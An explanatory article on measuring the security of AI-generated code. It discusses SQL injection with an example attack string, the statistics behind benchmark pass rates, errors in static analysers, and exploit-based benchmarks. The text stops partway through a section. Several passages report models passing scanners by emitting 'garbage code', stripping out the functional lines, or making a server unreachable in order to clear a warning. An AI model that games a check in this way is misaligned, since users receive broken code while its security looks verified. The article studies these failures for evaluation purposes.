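# Building Safety into AI-Generated Code: Benchmark Scores and Construction-Time Guarantees

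## Two ways to support a claim that code is safe

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write computer programs. A programmer describes a function in ordinary language, or leaves a gap in existing code with a comment about what belongs there, and the model writes the code. Much of this code ends up on servers that strangers can reach, where one mistake may let an attacker read or destroy other people's data. A program is safe if no possible run, even on hostile input, shows any of a listed set of bad behaviours, such as corrupting memory or executing an attacker's commands. Assurance is justified confidence that a program is safe, along with the evidence for it.

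That evidence comes from two practices. Researchers build benchmarks, in which they give a model a fixed set of programming tasks, check its code for known kinds of flaw, and publish the pass rate, the share of tasks where they found none. Since long before language models existed, security engineers and programming-language researchers have chosen languages, libraries and proof tools that make certain flaws impossible, or possible only if someone deliberately bypasses the safeguards. A pass rate and a guarantee of this second kind support different claims.

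### A flawed database query

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that fetches a user's stored records whose title matches whatever the user typed into a search box. The records sit in a database, and programs address most databases in a query language named SQL. The model returns this Python:

```python
def find_records(db, user, criterion):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM records WHERE owner = '" + user
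             + "' AND title = '" + criterion + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Here `user` is the name of the person logged in, which the server has already checked, and `criterion` is the text from the search box. The function pastes both into the text of the query. If Ana searches for `tax`, the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM records WHERE owner = 'ana' AND title = 'tax'
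```

She gets her own tax records, as intended. But suppose she types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the box. The database now receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM records WHERE owner = 'ana' AND title = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark in Ana's input closes the title early, so the database treats the rest of what she typed as part of the command. SQL applies AND before OR, so 'a' = 'a' makes the whole condition true for every record, and Ana receives everybody's records.

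The attack string follows an example in *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains this numbered catalogue of kinds of software flaw, and benchmarks use its numbers to state which flaws they cover. On database servers that accept several statements at once, an attacker can also append a command that deletes the table. Filtering out suspicious characters works badly as a fix because some of those characters belong in the data. MITRE gives the example of the surname O'Reilly, which is recorded wrongly if the apostrophe is removed.

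Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, uses a task nearly identical to this example in the benchmark behind its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025). A Python function opens a database connection, and a comment asks for the rows whose id matches a value the user typed. The model can paste the value into the query or build the query safely, and the prompt does not mention security. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), an early study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, included three SQL scenarios, and Copilot did worst on the one that asked for a standalone function outside any web application. Models have since improved, with an 82% pass rate for SQL injection in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), so `find_records` as written above is now the less likely answer, but not a rare one.

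### Claims about a model and claims about a program

A vendor might say "this model's code passes 80 of 80 tasks" or "no run of this program can inject SQL."

A benchmark score describes a sample of a model's output. For example, testers might run a model with certain prompts and settings, collect 80 pieces of code and find nothing wrong with them. Applying that result to a program a customer requests later requires extrapolation, because that program was not in the sample. The model may also change after testing. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) note in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* that a developer can update a model, or the filters around it, while customers continue to use the same interface.

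The claim about injection concerns one program and all of its runs. Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design at Google*, writes such claims as invariants, properties that a system must keep "no matter what". His invariant for SQL covers every place where an application's code issues a query, every state the program can reach and every input from outside. In each case, the query text must consist only of trustworthy pieces, and untrusted values must be passed separately as parameters. The claim does not depend on who or what wrote the program, but it must be established again for the next program from the same model, or even for an edited version of this one.

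Running the program more often does not turn a claim about a sample into a claim about all runs. A tester could call `find_records` with a million ordinary titles and get a million correct answers, but that would still be a sample of runs, and one successful attack would refute the all-runs claim. Attackers also search for an input that works instead of drawing inputs at random.

A claim about all runs covers only the property it states. A version of `find_records` could pass the title safely as a parameter but fail to check the owner. It would satisfy Kern's SQL invariant and still show every user's matching records to anyone who guessed a title. Benchmarks that look only for flaws have a related gap. Veracode does not check whether generated code works, so a model could in principle pass by never running the query, though a manual check of a small subset found this to be extremely rare.

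Nobody can execute every possible run of a program, so a tool that establishes something about all of them has to analyze the program's text. Such a checker is sound for a class of flaw if every program it accepts is free of flaws in that class. A sound checker therefore has no false negatives (flaws it fails to report) within its class, but it usually has some false positives (warnings about harmless code). A theorem from Henry Rice's 1951 dissertation implies that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into those that can misbehave in a given way and those that cannot. A checker must therefore sometimes miss flaws, reject good code, or fail to reach an answer, and a sound one errs towards rejecting good code.

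Most tools that scan finished code accept some false negatives instead. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by researchers in the field, defines a sound analysis as one whose result models all possible executions, and says its authors know of no realistic whole-program tool that avoids deliberately unsound choices. Its standard example is `eval`, a JavaScript feature that runs a piece of text as code. A practical analyser may assume that `eval` does nothing, because assuming that it could do anything would produce too many false warnings. The manifesto defends this as sensible engineering for bug-finding, which seems right, but it limits what a clean scan can show. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark whose scanners reported almost nothing, concludes that the lack of findings is evidence "about the tools and the corpus" and does not show that the code is secure.

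A language can avoid the problem by rejecting programs that its checker cannot verify. This lets a compiler for a memory-safe language guarantee a property of every program it accepts. Some type checkers are unsound but still useful, and the manifesto lists TypeScript's among them.

### What a perfect score still allows

How much would a score of 80 out of 80 establish, taken at face value? The score is hypothetical, since the best model in the summer 2026 results of Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) passed 68%, but it is the best possible result on a benchmark of that size.

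Surgeons worked through the same problem decades ago. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, was responding to colleagues who reported series of operations without a single serious complication, and popularised a rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Let p be the chance that the model's code for one task contains the flaw. If the tasks are independent, the chance that n tasks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean sweep would happen only one time in twenty:

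(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 80, the shortcut gives 3.75% and the exact formula gives 3.7%. A model that writes flawed code for one task in 27 would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score.

That may sound tolerable until one counts the places where a real program could go wrong. Kern puts the number of situations in a typical application where a developer could introduce a memory or injection flaw at many hundreds, if not thousands. Take a modest 100 places, each with a 3.7% chance of a flaw. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.963¹⁰⁰, or about 2%, and the expected number of flaws is between three and four. Larger benchmarks help, but slowly:

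| Clean independent tasks | Flaw rate still allowed (95% confidence) | Chance that 100 places are all clean, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 74% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 95% |

These are worst cases compatible with the data. The true rate behind a perfect score could be far below 3.7%, and Eypasch warns that a wide interval from a small series is not a sign that the risk is high. But the benchmark cannot distinguish a good model from a mediocre one that scored well by chance.

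The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that they resemble real use. Both assumptions are doubtful.

Veracode's 80 tasks may not be independent. They cover four kinds of flaw in four programming languages, with five variants of each combination. The variants differ in structure and naming, but a model that knows the safe way to query a database from Python will probably use it in all five. If a model always passes or fails all five variants together, the benchmark has 16 independent observations, and a perfect score is consistent with a flaw rate as high as 17%. Only five tasks test SQL injection in Python, and passing all five is consistent with a flaw rate as high as 45%, even if they are fully independent.

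Some recent papers account for this in their statistics. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) draws its tasks from 51 software projects and computes its intervals by resampling whole projects, because tasks from the same project resemble one another. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) collected 2,705 runs but treats the task as the unit of inference, because repeated runs of one task are not independent observations. With that correction, none of its comparisons between methods was statistically significant.

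Dependence between queries in the finished program has the opposite effect. Veracode expects a model to imitate the queries around the gap it is filling. If it does, the queries in the 100 places will tend to be safe or unsafe together. In the extreme case where they are always all safe or all unsafe, the chance of a clean program rises from 2% to 96%, and in the remaining 4% of cases every query is injectable. Real programs presumably lie somewhere in between, and a pass rate on isolated functions doesn't show where.

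Benchmark designers choose tasks for reasons other than resemblance to real use. Veracode strips away context to isolate the model's own preference. Ji and colleagues tested five models with 67 C prompts from a set written to provoke particular weaknesses, and say that the prompts need not mimic an average user. The rate of insecure code from such prompts could easily be higher than in everyday work, but it could also be lower, since everyday work involves large codebases where the danger depends on code in another file. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) used 119 tasks covering 31 kinds of weakness, but cautions that single-function tasks may not represent development across a whole repository.

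*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey of the field, grades evidence by the claims it can support. A repeatable benchmark supports comparisons within a fixed configuration. Tests or working exploits in realistic projects support claims about systems, but only for the projects sampled.

False negatives loosen the bound further. If the benchmark's checker catches only half of the flaws in its class, finding none in 80 tasks is consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%, double the earlier figure. Correcting for this requires a separate measurement of how many flaws the checker misses, which is often unavailable.

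### Secure by design

Security engineers who distrust this arithmetic try to change the conditions under which people write code. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines secure by design as building products in a way that "reasonably protects" against attackers exploiting defects. CISA and the FBI apply the idea to SQL injection in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert that followed a campaign against a file-transfer product that affected thousands of organisations. They ask manufacturers to remove the whole class of flaw by enforcing parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never reads a value as a command. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered the technique since 2004. Kern explains that this did not eliminate the flaw because developers sometimes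 forget the advice and reviewers miss the lapse in a large codebase. He compares the situation to an extension cord with a plug at both ends, which no warning label would make safe. Google therefore moved the responsibility from individual developers to the languages and libraries, where a type system can make the compiler reject a query like the one in `find_records`. A construction-time guarantee is a property that engineers establish in this way, for every run of a program before it first runs.

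The two kinds of evidence can work together. Suppose a checker is sound for a class of flaw, and a model writes code that the checker accepts only 30% of the time. That pass rate would be alarming if the code were used unchecked. With the checker, the developer discards rejected attempts and asks the model again, which takes a little over three tries on average if the attempts are independent, and every accepted program is free of that flaw. The pass rate then measures how many attempts the developer needs, not how safe the accepted code is. Testing samples of the code is still the practical way to look for flaws the guarantee doesn't cover, such as a missing check on who owns a record. People also rely largely on testing to find mistakes in the checker, the compiler and the database, which the guarantee depends on.

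## Scores from static analysers

A static analyser searches source code for flaws without running it, and many published figures on AI-written code come from benchmarks that use one to decide what passes. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviews nine studies of model-written code that leading software-engineering journals and conferences published in 2025. Eight of the nine used static analysers to score the code, and in four, no person inspected any of it.

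### How researchers build such a benchmark

Veracode's first *GenAI Code Security Report*, from July 2025, explains each design decision, so it makes a good example.

Designing such a benchmark starts with choosing which flaws to test for. Veracode chose SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection, and the use of a broken or outdated encryption algorithm. In cross-site scripting, a web page includes text that an attacker typed, and another visitor's browser runs it as code. In log injection, an attacker puts line breaks into some input to forge entries in the program's log. All four flaws fall under the OWASP Top Ten, a standard list of web application risks, and in each case a programmer can do the requested job with or without the flaw. Veracode left out path manipulation, where a user supplies a file name that leads to files they should not see, because only someone who knows the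 application can tell which files those are.

Veracode also limited the benchmark to flaws that its own scanner detects accurately, so that nobody would need to review the results by hand. This makes the verdicts on these four flaws more trustworthy, but it excludes flaws that the scanner detects poorly. For example, static analysers mostly miss absent permission checks, and the benchmark doesn't test for them.

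The 80 tasks are functions with a gap to fill, written in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. The designers tried to avoid variable names that would reveal whether a value needs cleaning. The prompts do not mention security because Veracode thinks programmers concentrate on what the code should do and do not always notice when a request has security implications.

The model's answer then goes to a compiler. Veracode counts the answers that fail to compile but does not scan them. Its scanner checks the rest for the flaw that the task makes possible. It follows data between functions but ignores the order of statements and which branch a run takes. In principle, such a tool can mistake a variable that the code has already cleaned for one that is still dangerous.

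Scoring generated code with static analysers goes back to *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot. It built 89 scenarios around weaknesses on MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones, collected 1,689 programs and judged about 40% of them vulnerable, mostly with GitHub's analyser CodeQL, which remained the usual tool in later work. SecurityEval followed in 2022 with 130 Python prompts. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) warns that SecurityEval's material comes from example code on MITRE's web pages, which models may have seen in training. CyberSecEval, which Meta released in 2023, covers several languages, but its reference answers are fragments of functions, so it is hard to test whether the generated code works.

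### Five editions of Veracode's results

In the first Veracode test, more than 100 models passed an average of 55% of the tasks. A year later, after a summer round with 11 new models, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average at 56%. Meanwhile, syntax errors nearly disappeared, as the share of answers that compiled rose from about half in 2023 to 99.9% by summer 2026.

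The averages hide a split between the four flaws that has lasted through every edition:

| | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Plain average of the four | 48% | 49% | 49% | 50% |
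| Average that Veracode reports | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Veracode's explanation for the split is convincing. A parameterised query is the right choice whether or not the input is hostile, so a model can choose it without knowing anything else about the program. To prevent cross-site scripting or log injection, the programmer has to know which variables carry text from outside, and a single function often does not show this. Veracode acknowledges that models given only the function cannot find out. A model could pass by cleaning every variable, but in a real program it would sometimes clean the same text twice, and readers would see stray codes in place of ampersands. Half of the benchmark therefore measures whether a model cleans data by habit when it cannot know if it should. Veracode tests the models alone, whereas a programming agent that can open the rest of the project has more information.

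Java is also far behind, at 28.5% in the first edition and about 31% in the latest, while the other three languages have stayed between 55% and 64%. Veracode suspects the cause is public Java code, much of which dates from before programmers understood SQL injection.

The split also explains why so many models score about the same. A model that always passed the two easier categories and always failed the other two would score 50%, and six of the 11 models in the summer 2026 round scored between 50% and 53%. To do much better, a model has to clean data by default. In the October 2025 round, Veracode (2025) reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5. Even if GPT-5 Mini made no mistakes with queries and encryption, it must have passed at least 44% of the tasks on cross-site scripting and log injection, against an industry average of about 13%. The other companies' new models scored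 much lower in that round, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%, Grok 4 at 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59%.

Veracode attributes GPT-5's score to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers. GPT-5-chat, a version that does not reason, scored 52%. In the summer 2026 data, reasoning models averaged 56% and the others 51%, so reasoning seems to help, but far less in most models than in GPT-5.

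OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the summer 2026 round with 68%. A summary sheet, Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), compares this with the previous year's 72% and concludes that "even the best got worse". On 80 tasks, a four-point drop is about three functions. The usual 95% margin of error for a score near 70% on 80 independent tasks is ten points either way, and these tasks are probably not independent. The difference between the two leaders' scores is therefore too small to show that either performed better.

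In October 2026 Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began, with the average rising to 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place with 73%. In its press release, Veracode described 73% as a record that broke "the previous high of 68%", but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The best score rose by one point in a year, which is equivalent to less than one task.

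The rise in the average is harder to interpret. Vonk (2026), in the blog post *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, calculates that the 18 scores on the leaderboard average 62%, but the scores for the four kinds of flaw average only 50% and those for the four languages 53%. The score for cross-site scripting rose by three points and the other categories barely moved, which accounts for less than one of the six points gained overall. Veracode also tested 11 models in the summer and 18 in the autumn, so part of the gain may come from the change of models.

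The mismatch is older than Vonk's post. If each flaw has 20 tasks and nearly every answer compiles, the overall average should equal the plain average of the four categories. Veracode's overall average was already seven points above that in July 2025, and 12 points above it by October 2026 (last two rows of the table). The category rates may cover every model since the series began while the overall average covers only the newest. That would also explain why the category rates hardly move, but not why the first edition has a gap. Veracode has not published its weighting.

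Veracode scores the benchmark with the scanner it sells. The summer 2026 press release ends by recommending its products Veracode Fix and Package Firewall. According to Vonk, the October post argues that a middling model plus Veracode's scanner beats the best model without one. Low pass rates are good for Veracode's business. That doesn't make the numbers false, and Veracode has good reasons to build an accurate tool, since its customers scan millions of programs. But the first report calls the scanner's results on these flaws "very accurate" without giving an error rate.

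### How often scanners are wrong

Recall and precision describe a scanner's errors. Recall is the share of flawed programs that the scanner flags, and precision is the share of flagged programs that are flawed. To measure either, someone has to establish by other means which programs are flawed.

Firouzi and Ghafari did this by hand for two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL. They took 108 programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, with each task targeting one weakness. For each task they examined ten answers from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, 1,080 samples in all. Other researchers had generated the samples by asking the model to criticise and improve its own code. One reviewer labelled every sample for the weakness its task targeted, and a second independently labelled one sample per task. The two agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance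 and 1 is complete agreement).

The reviewers found 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep passed 60%, which looks like an excellent result until one compares the verdicts sample by sample. The published precision and recall imply roughly these counts:

| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of about 420 flawed samples | 230 | 140 |
| Flagged, of about 660 secure samples | 210 | 70 |
| Recall | 54% | 34% |
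| Precision | 52% | 67% |
| Pass rate the scanner gives | 60% | 80% |
| Pass rate the reviewers gave | 61% | 61% |

Semgrep missed about 190 flawed samples and raised about 210 false alarms, so the total number it flagged was nearly right. CodeQL raised fewer false alarms but missed two-thirds of the flawed samples, which made its pass rate 19 points too high. The paper reports that 65% of Semgrep's verdicts and 61% of CodeQL's were correct. A tool that called every sample secure would also have been right 61% of the time. CodeQL's precision and recall imply that about 68% of its verdicts were correct, so the published numbers are not fully consistent, but neither figure is high. Counting only the samples that both tools flagged raises precision to 76% and lowers recall to 30%.

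These error rates do not transfer to Veracode's benchmark, because Veracode uses a different scanner and could fairly say it picked flaws that scanner handles well. They do apply to the many academic studies that use CodeQL or Semgrep on a wide range of weaknesses.

Dai and colleagues also found that CodeQL missed more than 20% of the flaws in their data. One of their examples shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a flaw. The task was to run a backup script that the caller names and to log the result. The generated function passes the script's name to the operating system's command interpreter, and CodeQL reports nothing. The researchers count this as command injection because the function does not check the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run the caller's script, so whether the code is dangerous depends on who can call the function. Neither the scanner nor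 the benchmark has that information.

If a scanner's error rates were stable, researchers could correct for them. Let v be the true share of flawed programs, r the scanner's recall and a its false-alarm rate, the share of secure programs that it flags. The share it flags in total is then

f = r·v + a·(1 − v), which gives v = (f − a) / (r − a).

In the hand review, CodeQL flagged about 20% of all samples (f), about 11% of the secure ones (a) and 34% of the vulnerable ones (r). The formula therefore gives v = 0.39, which matches the share the reviewers found vulnerable because the error rates come from the same samples. The correction would work on a new benchmark only if those error rates also held there.

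Scores from static analysers do not carry over to other tests of security. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, compared two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, with three separate security tests. SecEvalPlus has 140 Python tasks, each with its own security tests. BaxBench has the model write a small web server and then launches real attacks on it. For RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks, the researchers had another language model judge whether an attacker could exploit the code. They considered only programs that worked as required, and counted a program as flagged if either scanner reported something.

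| Benchmark | Model | Insecure | Flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87% | 6% | 6% | 83% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 81% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62% | 4% | 4% | 75% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 67% | 83% | 88% | 70% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 41% | 34% | 32% | 39% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 57% | 76% | 80% | 60% |
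| | Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 77% | 81% | 61% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 46% | 90% | 94% | 48% |

The static analysers' recall ranges from 4% to 94%. It is high on RiskyPy because the benchmark includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a trial model's solution. Most of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus contain nothing a pattern-matching rule could recognise. A study that scored them with these scanners would report a pass rate of about 95% for models whose working programs usually fail a security test.

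Precision is no more reassuring when compared with the share of insecure programs overall. Attackers could break into 39% of the DeepSeek servers in BaxBench that the scanners flagged, compared with 41% of all DeepSeek's working servers. A flag therefore did not help predict whether a server was exploitable. The only BaxBench row with high recall is based on just 12 working programs.

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three collections and studied the 654 that produced no warnings. An agent based on a small language model read each of these files five times and proposed a weakness if at least three readings agreed. A second agent based on the same model then wrote attack programs and ran them against the file in an isolated container. The first agent proposed weaknesses in 235 files, and the second confirmed or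 partly confirmed an exploit in 95, or 14.5% of the 654. Neither scanner had flagged any file for several of the most common confirmed weaknesses, such as predictable random numbers and password hashes that are too quick to compute.

The researchers stress that the one-in-seven figure is not an estimate for everyday AI-written code. Their collections consist of security test material, including 424 files that a language model had written to be vulnerable, and the second agent confirmed 34% of the proposed weaknesses in one collection but 5% in another. The figure isn't a firm lower bound either. The second agent tested only what the first had proposed, which would make the count too low, but the same model wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked, so it may have counted some failed attacks as successes. The study does establish that code can pass scans by two popular tools and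 still contain flaws that someone can demonstrate by running it.

### Code that passes because it does nothing

A scanner that looks for dangerous lines will approve an empty program. This rarely happened in Veracode's benchmark, where the models were trying to complete a function and had no instruction to avoid flaws. It is a bigger concern for methods that push a model towards secure code.

Dai and colleagues examined four such methods in a study also circulated as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. SVEN and SafeCoder retrain a model on examples of flawed and repaired code. CodeGuard+ leaves the model unchanged but steers its choice of each next word towards secure code. PromSec repeatedly rewrites the request until a scanner finds no flaws. Developers of such methods usually measured security on one set of tasks and usefulness on another, so a method could ruin the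 code in the security tasks without anyone noticing.

The study tested the same code for both security and correctness. It used two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each, with unit tests to check whether the code worked, and three static analysers and two language models to look for flaws. The methods improved security somewhat but often broke working code, and many of them lowered the model's score on the combined measure compared with using no method. Some of the "secure" programs had just lost the vulnerable lines, and others were what the researchers call "garbage code", unrelated to the task. In one example, a model had to create a set of files containing random numbers. Its original answer passed every unit test but let a caller write outside the intended folder. With CodeGuard+, the same model produced only the import lines and the function's name, which any scanner would pass.

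The researchers propose a score called SAFE to stop empty functions from earning credit. A program gets 0 if a checker finds a flaw. Otherwise it gets (e^p − 1)/(e − 1), where p is the share of unit tests it passes. A program with no detected flaws scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.38 if it passes half, and 0 if it passes none. Each additional test passed adds more to the score than the one before. SAFE solves the problem of empty functions, but it still relies on the checker to detect flaws.

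### When the same scanner guides the model and grades it

Developers can use scanners to repair code as well as score it, by passing a warning back to the model and asking for a fix. Many tools now do this automatically. This creates a measurement problem when researchers then use the same scanner to show that the code has improved.

When a scanner flags a line, the model can remove the warning by fixing the flaw, by rewriting the line so that the scanner's rule no longer matches it, or by breaking the program. All three lower the number of warnings, but only the first makes a working program safer. A lower count from the same scanner that guided the changes therefore does not show which of the three happened.

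Lunghi and colleagues tested ways of giving a model warnings from Semgrep, a static analyser, while it writes code. In one method, a control program runs Semgrep each time the model finishes a line. If Semgrep flags a line, the control program deletes that line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the model's instructions, and lets the model continue. If the same warning returns, the model rewrites the code from the beginning, because an early choice, such as which library to import, may have caused it. A second method writes the warning into the code as a comment instead. They compared these methods with older ones that repair finished code, and with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own work without a scanner.

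In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, scanner-guided methods produced a significantly higher share of programs that worked and raised no warnings than the unguided model did. When the separate judge assessed security instead of the scanner, the share of programs that worked and were secure rose significantly in two comparisons and fell in seven.

In one case, much of the apparent gain came from programs that did not work. Repair with Semgrep cut the share of the smaller Qwen model's programs that were flagged from 74% to 1.4%, but 52% of its programs were then free of warnings and broken. The share that were both working and secure fell from 31.5% to 27.4%.

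Even the best result is smaller under the independent judge. For DeepSeek, the line-by-line method raised the share of working programs without warnings from 10% to 57%, but the share of working and secure programs only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Self-Refine reached 63.5% on the second measure without a scanner.

BaxBench's specification requires the server to accept connections from other machines, but Semgrep has a rule that warns against this. In 79 of 83 cases, the models followed the warning and made the server unreachable, although they had been instructed to prioritise the task. For DeepSeek, the share of working servers fell from 66% to 48%. The share that the researchers could break into also fell, from 32% to 22%, largely because attacks could no longer reach many of the servers.

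The language model used as the independent judge agreed with each of two experienced engineers on a little over 70% of the 50 RiskyPy programs they labelled. The engineers agreed with each other on only 33 of the 50, mostly because one was stricter. Such noisy judgements can hide real improvements, so guidance may still have helped in the ten comparisons that showed no significant gain. Those comparisons do show, however, that the scanner's own figures overstated the benefit of guidance.

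Warnings can still be good feedback. In the study, guidance during writing helped most with rules that have a local fix, such as replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one, and it helped the most capable of the three models. It used between 0.9 and 1.9 times as much generated text as the unguided model, while the older repair loops used up to 24 times as much. A developer who wants fewer unsafe XML parsers should probably use this guidance, but should check whether the code got safer with something other than the scanner that gave the warnings.

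### Comparing models with an imperfect scanner

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that comparing models doesn't require a perfect scanner. Scanners cost almost nothing to run. One command checks a whole folder of programs, whereas Pourleyli and colleagues needed ten agent runs for each candidate flaw, five to find a weakness and five to attack it. With a fixed set of rules, a scanner also gives the same code the same verdict every time, which was not true of the two engineers. And if the same scanner checks every model's code, its errors should affect all the models alike.

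This argument works if recall r and the false-alarm rate a are the same for every model, and r is larger than a. By the formula above, the flagged share f then rises steadily with the true share v, so the scores rank the models correctly even if every score is wrong. The argument fails if the scanner recognises one model's style of flaw but not another's.

The results from Lunghi and colleagues, which cover three models on three benchmarks, offer a small test of whether scanners rank models correctly by safety. On SecEvalPlus and BaxBench they did, with DeepSeek safest and the smaller Qwen model least safe, even though the scanners missed about 95% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek again had the fewest insecure programs, 46% against 57% and 58% for the other two models, but the scanners ranked it last because they flagged it most often, 90% of the time against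 76% and 77%. Three models are too few to show how often such reversals happen, but this one occurred on the benchmark whose tasks most favoured the scanners.

A scanner's results are more reliable when the question is narrow and the difference large. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers, who had to decide only whether one named weakness was present, agreed almost perfectly, and a scanner rule can often answer that kind of question too. Veracode found that models handle database queries far better than log entries. That comparison concerns single named flaws, and the gap of about 70 points has appeared in every edition, so only a very inaccurate scanner would produce it by mistake. Veracode's ranking of individual models is much less reliable, because first place in 2025 and first place in summer 2026 differed by about three functions, and a few scanner errors could reverse the order.

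## Scores from attacks on running programs

A scanner predicts how a program will behave from its text. Testers can also run the program, send it hostile input and watch what happens. *A.S.E 2.0* traces how benchmarks moved toward this kind of testing. Early benchmarks asked for snippets, which a scanner or a person judged. Later ones ran functions and complete applications, and the most recent have a model work in a real software project that once had a known vulnerability. Many of these benchmarks also test whether the code does its job and give credit only to programs that both work and withstand the attacks, so an empty function scores zero even though it passes any scan.

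### Functions judged by their outcomes

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks covering 31 kinds of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a precise description of what the function should do. The description never mentions security, but it includes enough detail to reveal the danger, such as that a value comes from a user.

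Two sets of tests then run the model's function. The functional tests compare its output with the expected output. The security tests depend on the weakness. They may time the function to see whether an input makes it run far too long, use a memory checker to catch C code that reads past the end of its data, or look for records that an injected command has changed. For each task, the researchers also wrote one solution that passes every test and another that passes the functional tests but fails a security test. These solutions show that the flaw is real and that a programmer can avoid it without giving up any required behaviour.

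One task asks for code that redirects a visitor to an address the visitor supplied. CodeQL's rule for unsafe redirects looks for particular careless checks, such as testing whether the address starts with a trusted name. Peng and colleagues show two equally careless versions that the rule misses because they are written slightly differently, and a safe version that it flags. CWEval tests the result the function returns, so it doesn't matter how the model wrote the check.

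The model attempts each task 100 times. If c of n attempts both work and are secure, the chance that k attempts drawn from them include at least one good one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. CWEval averages this over all tasks. With k = 1 it is simply the share of good attempts. A larger k rewards occasional success, so a task with 20 good attempts out of 100 scores 20% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 10. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can pick out the good attempt, which is difficult when the insecure ones work too. The scores for k = 1 are therefore closer to ordinary use. These are the 2025 results for the largest model in each of four families:

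| Model | Works (k = 1) | Works and is secure (k = 1) | Works and is secure (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 47% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 38% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 36% | 54% |

Well over a third of the working programs failed a security test. An instruction to write secure code raised the scores of some of the smaller models by a few points and slightly lowered the score of one. Retraining CodeLlama-7B with SafeCoder, a method that Dai and colleagues also examined, cut the share of its programs that worked from 31% to 15%, and the share that both worked and were secure from 14% to 7%. SafeCoder's developers, who measured function on separate tasks, had found no loss of function.

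In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran CWEval on 32 models from seven families, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. They followed three successive releases of each family and collected 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first, but no family closed the gap between working code and secure working code. With a single attempt per task, Google's newest flagship in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not narrow the gap significantly, because it had improved almost as fast at writing working code as it had at security. Models with openly published weights did as well on this measure as proprietary ones.

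The averages don't show that the newest proprietary models again made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had stopped making. Most models still failed on log injection. Veracode found the same using a scanner, so its result is unlikely to be an artifact of the scanner.

### One server, from prompt to exploit

In BaxBench, the model must write not just a function but a complete back end, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The model builds each of the 28 scenarios in 14 web frameworks across six programming languages, for 392 tasks in total.

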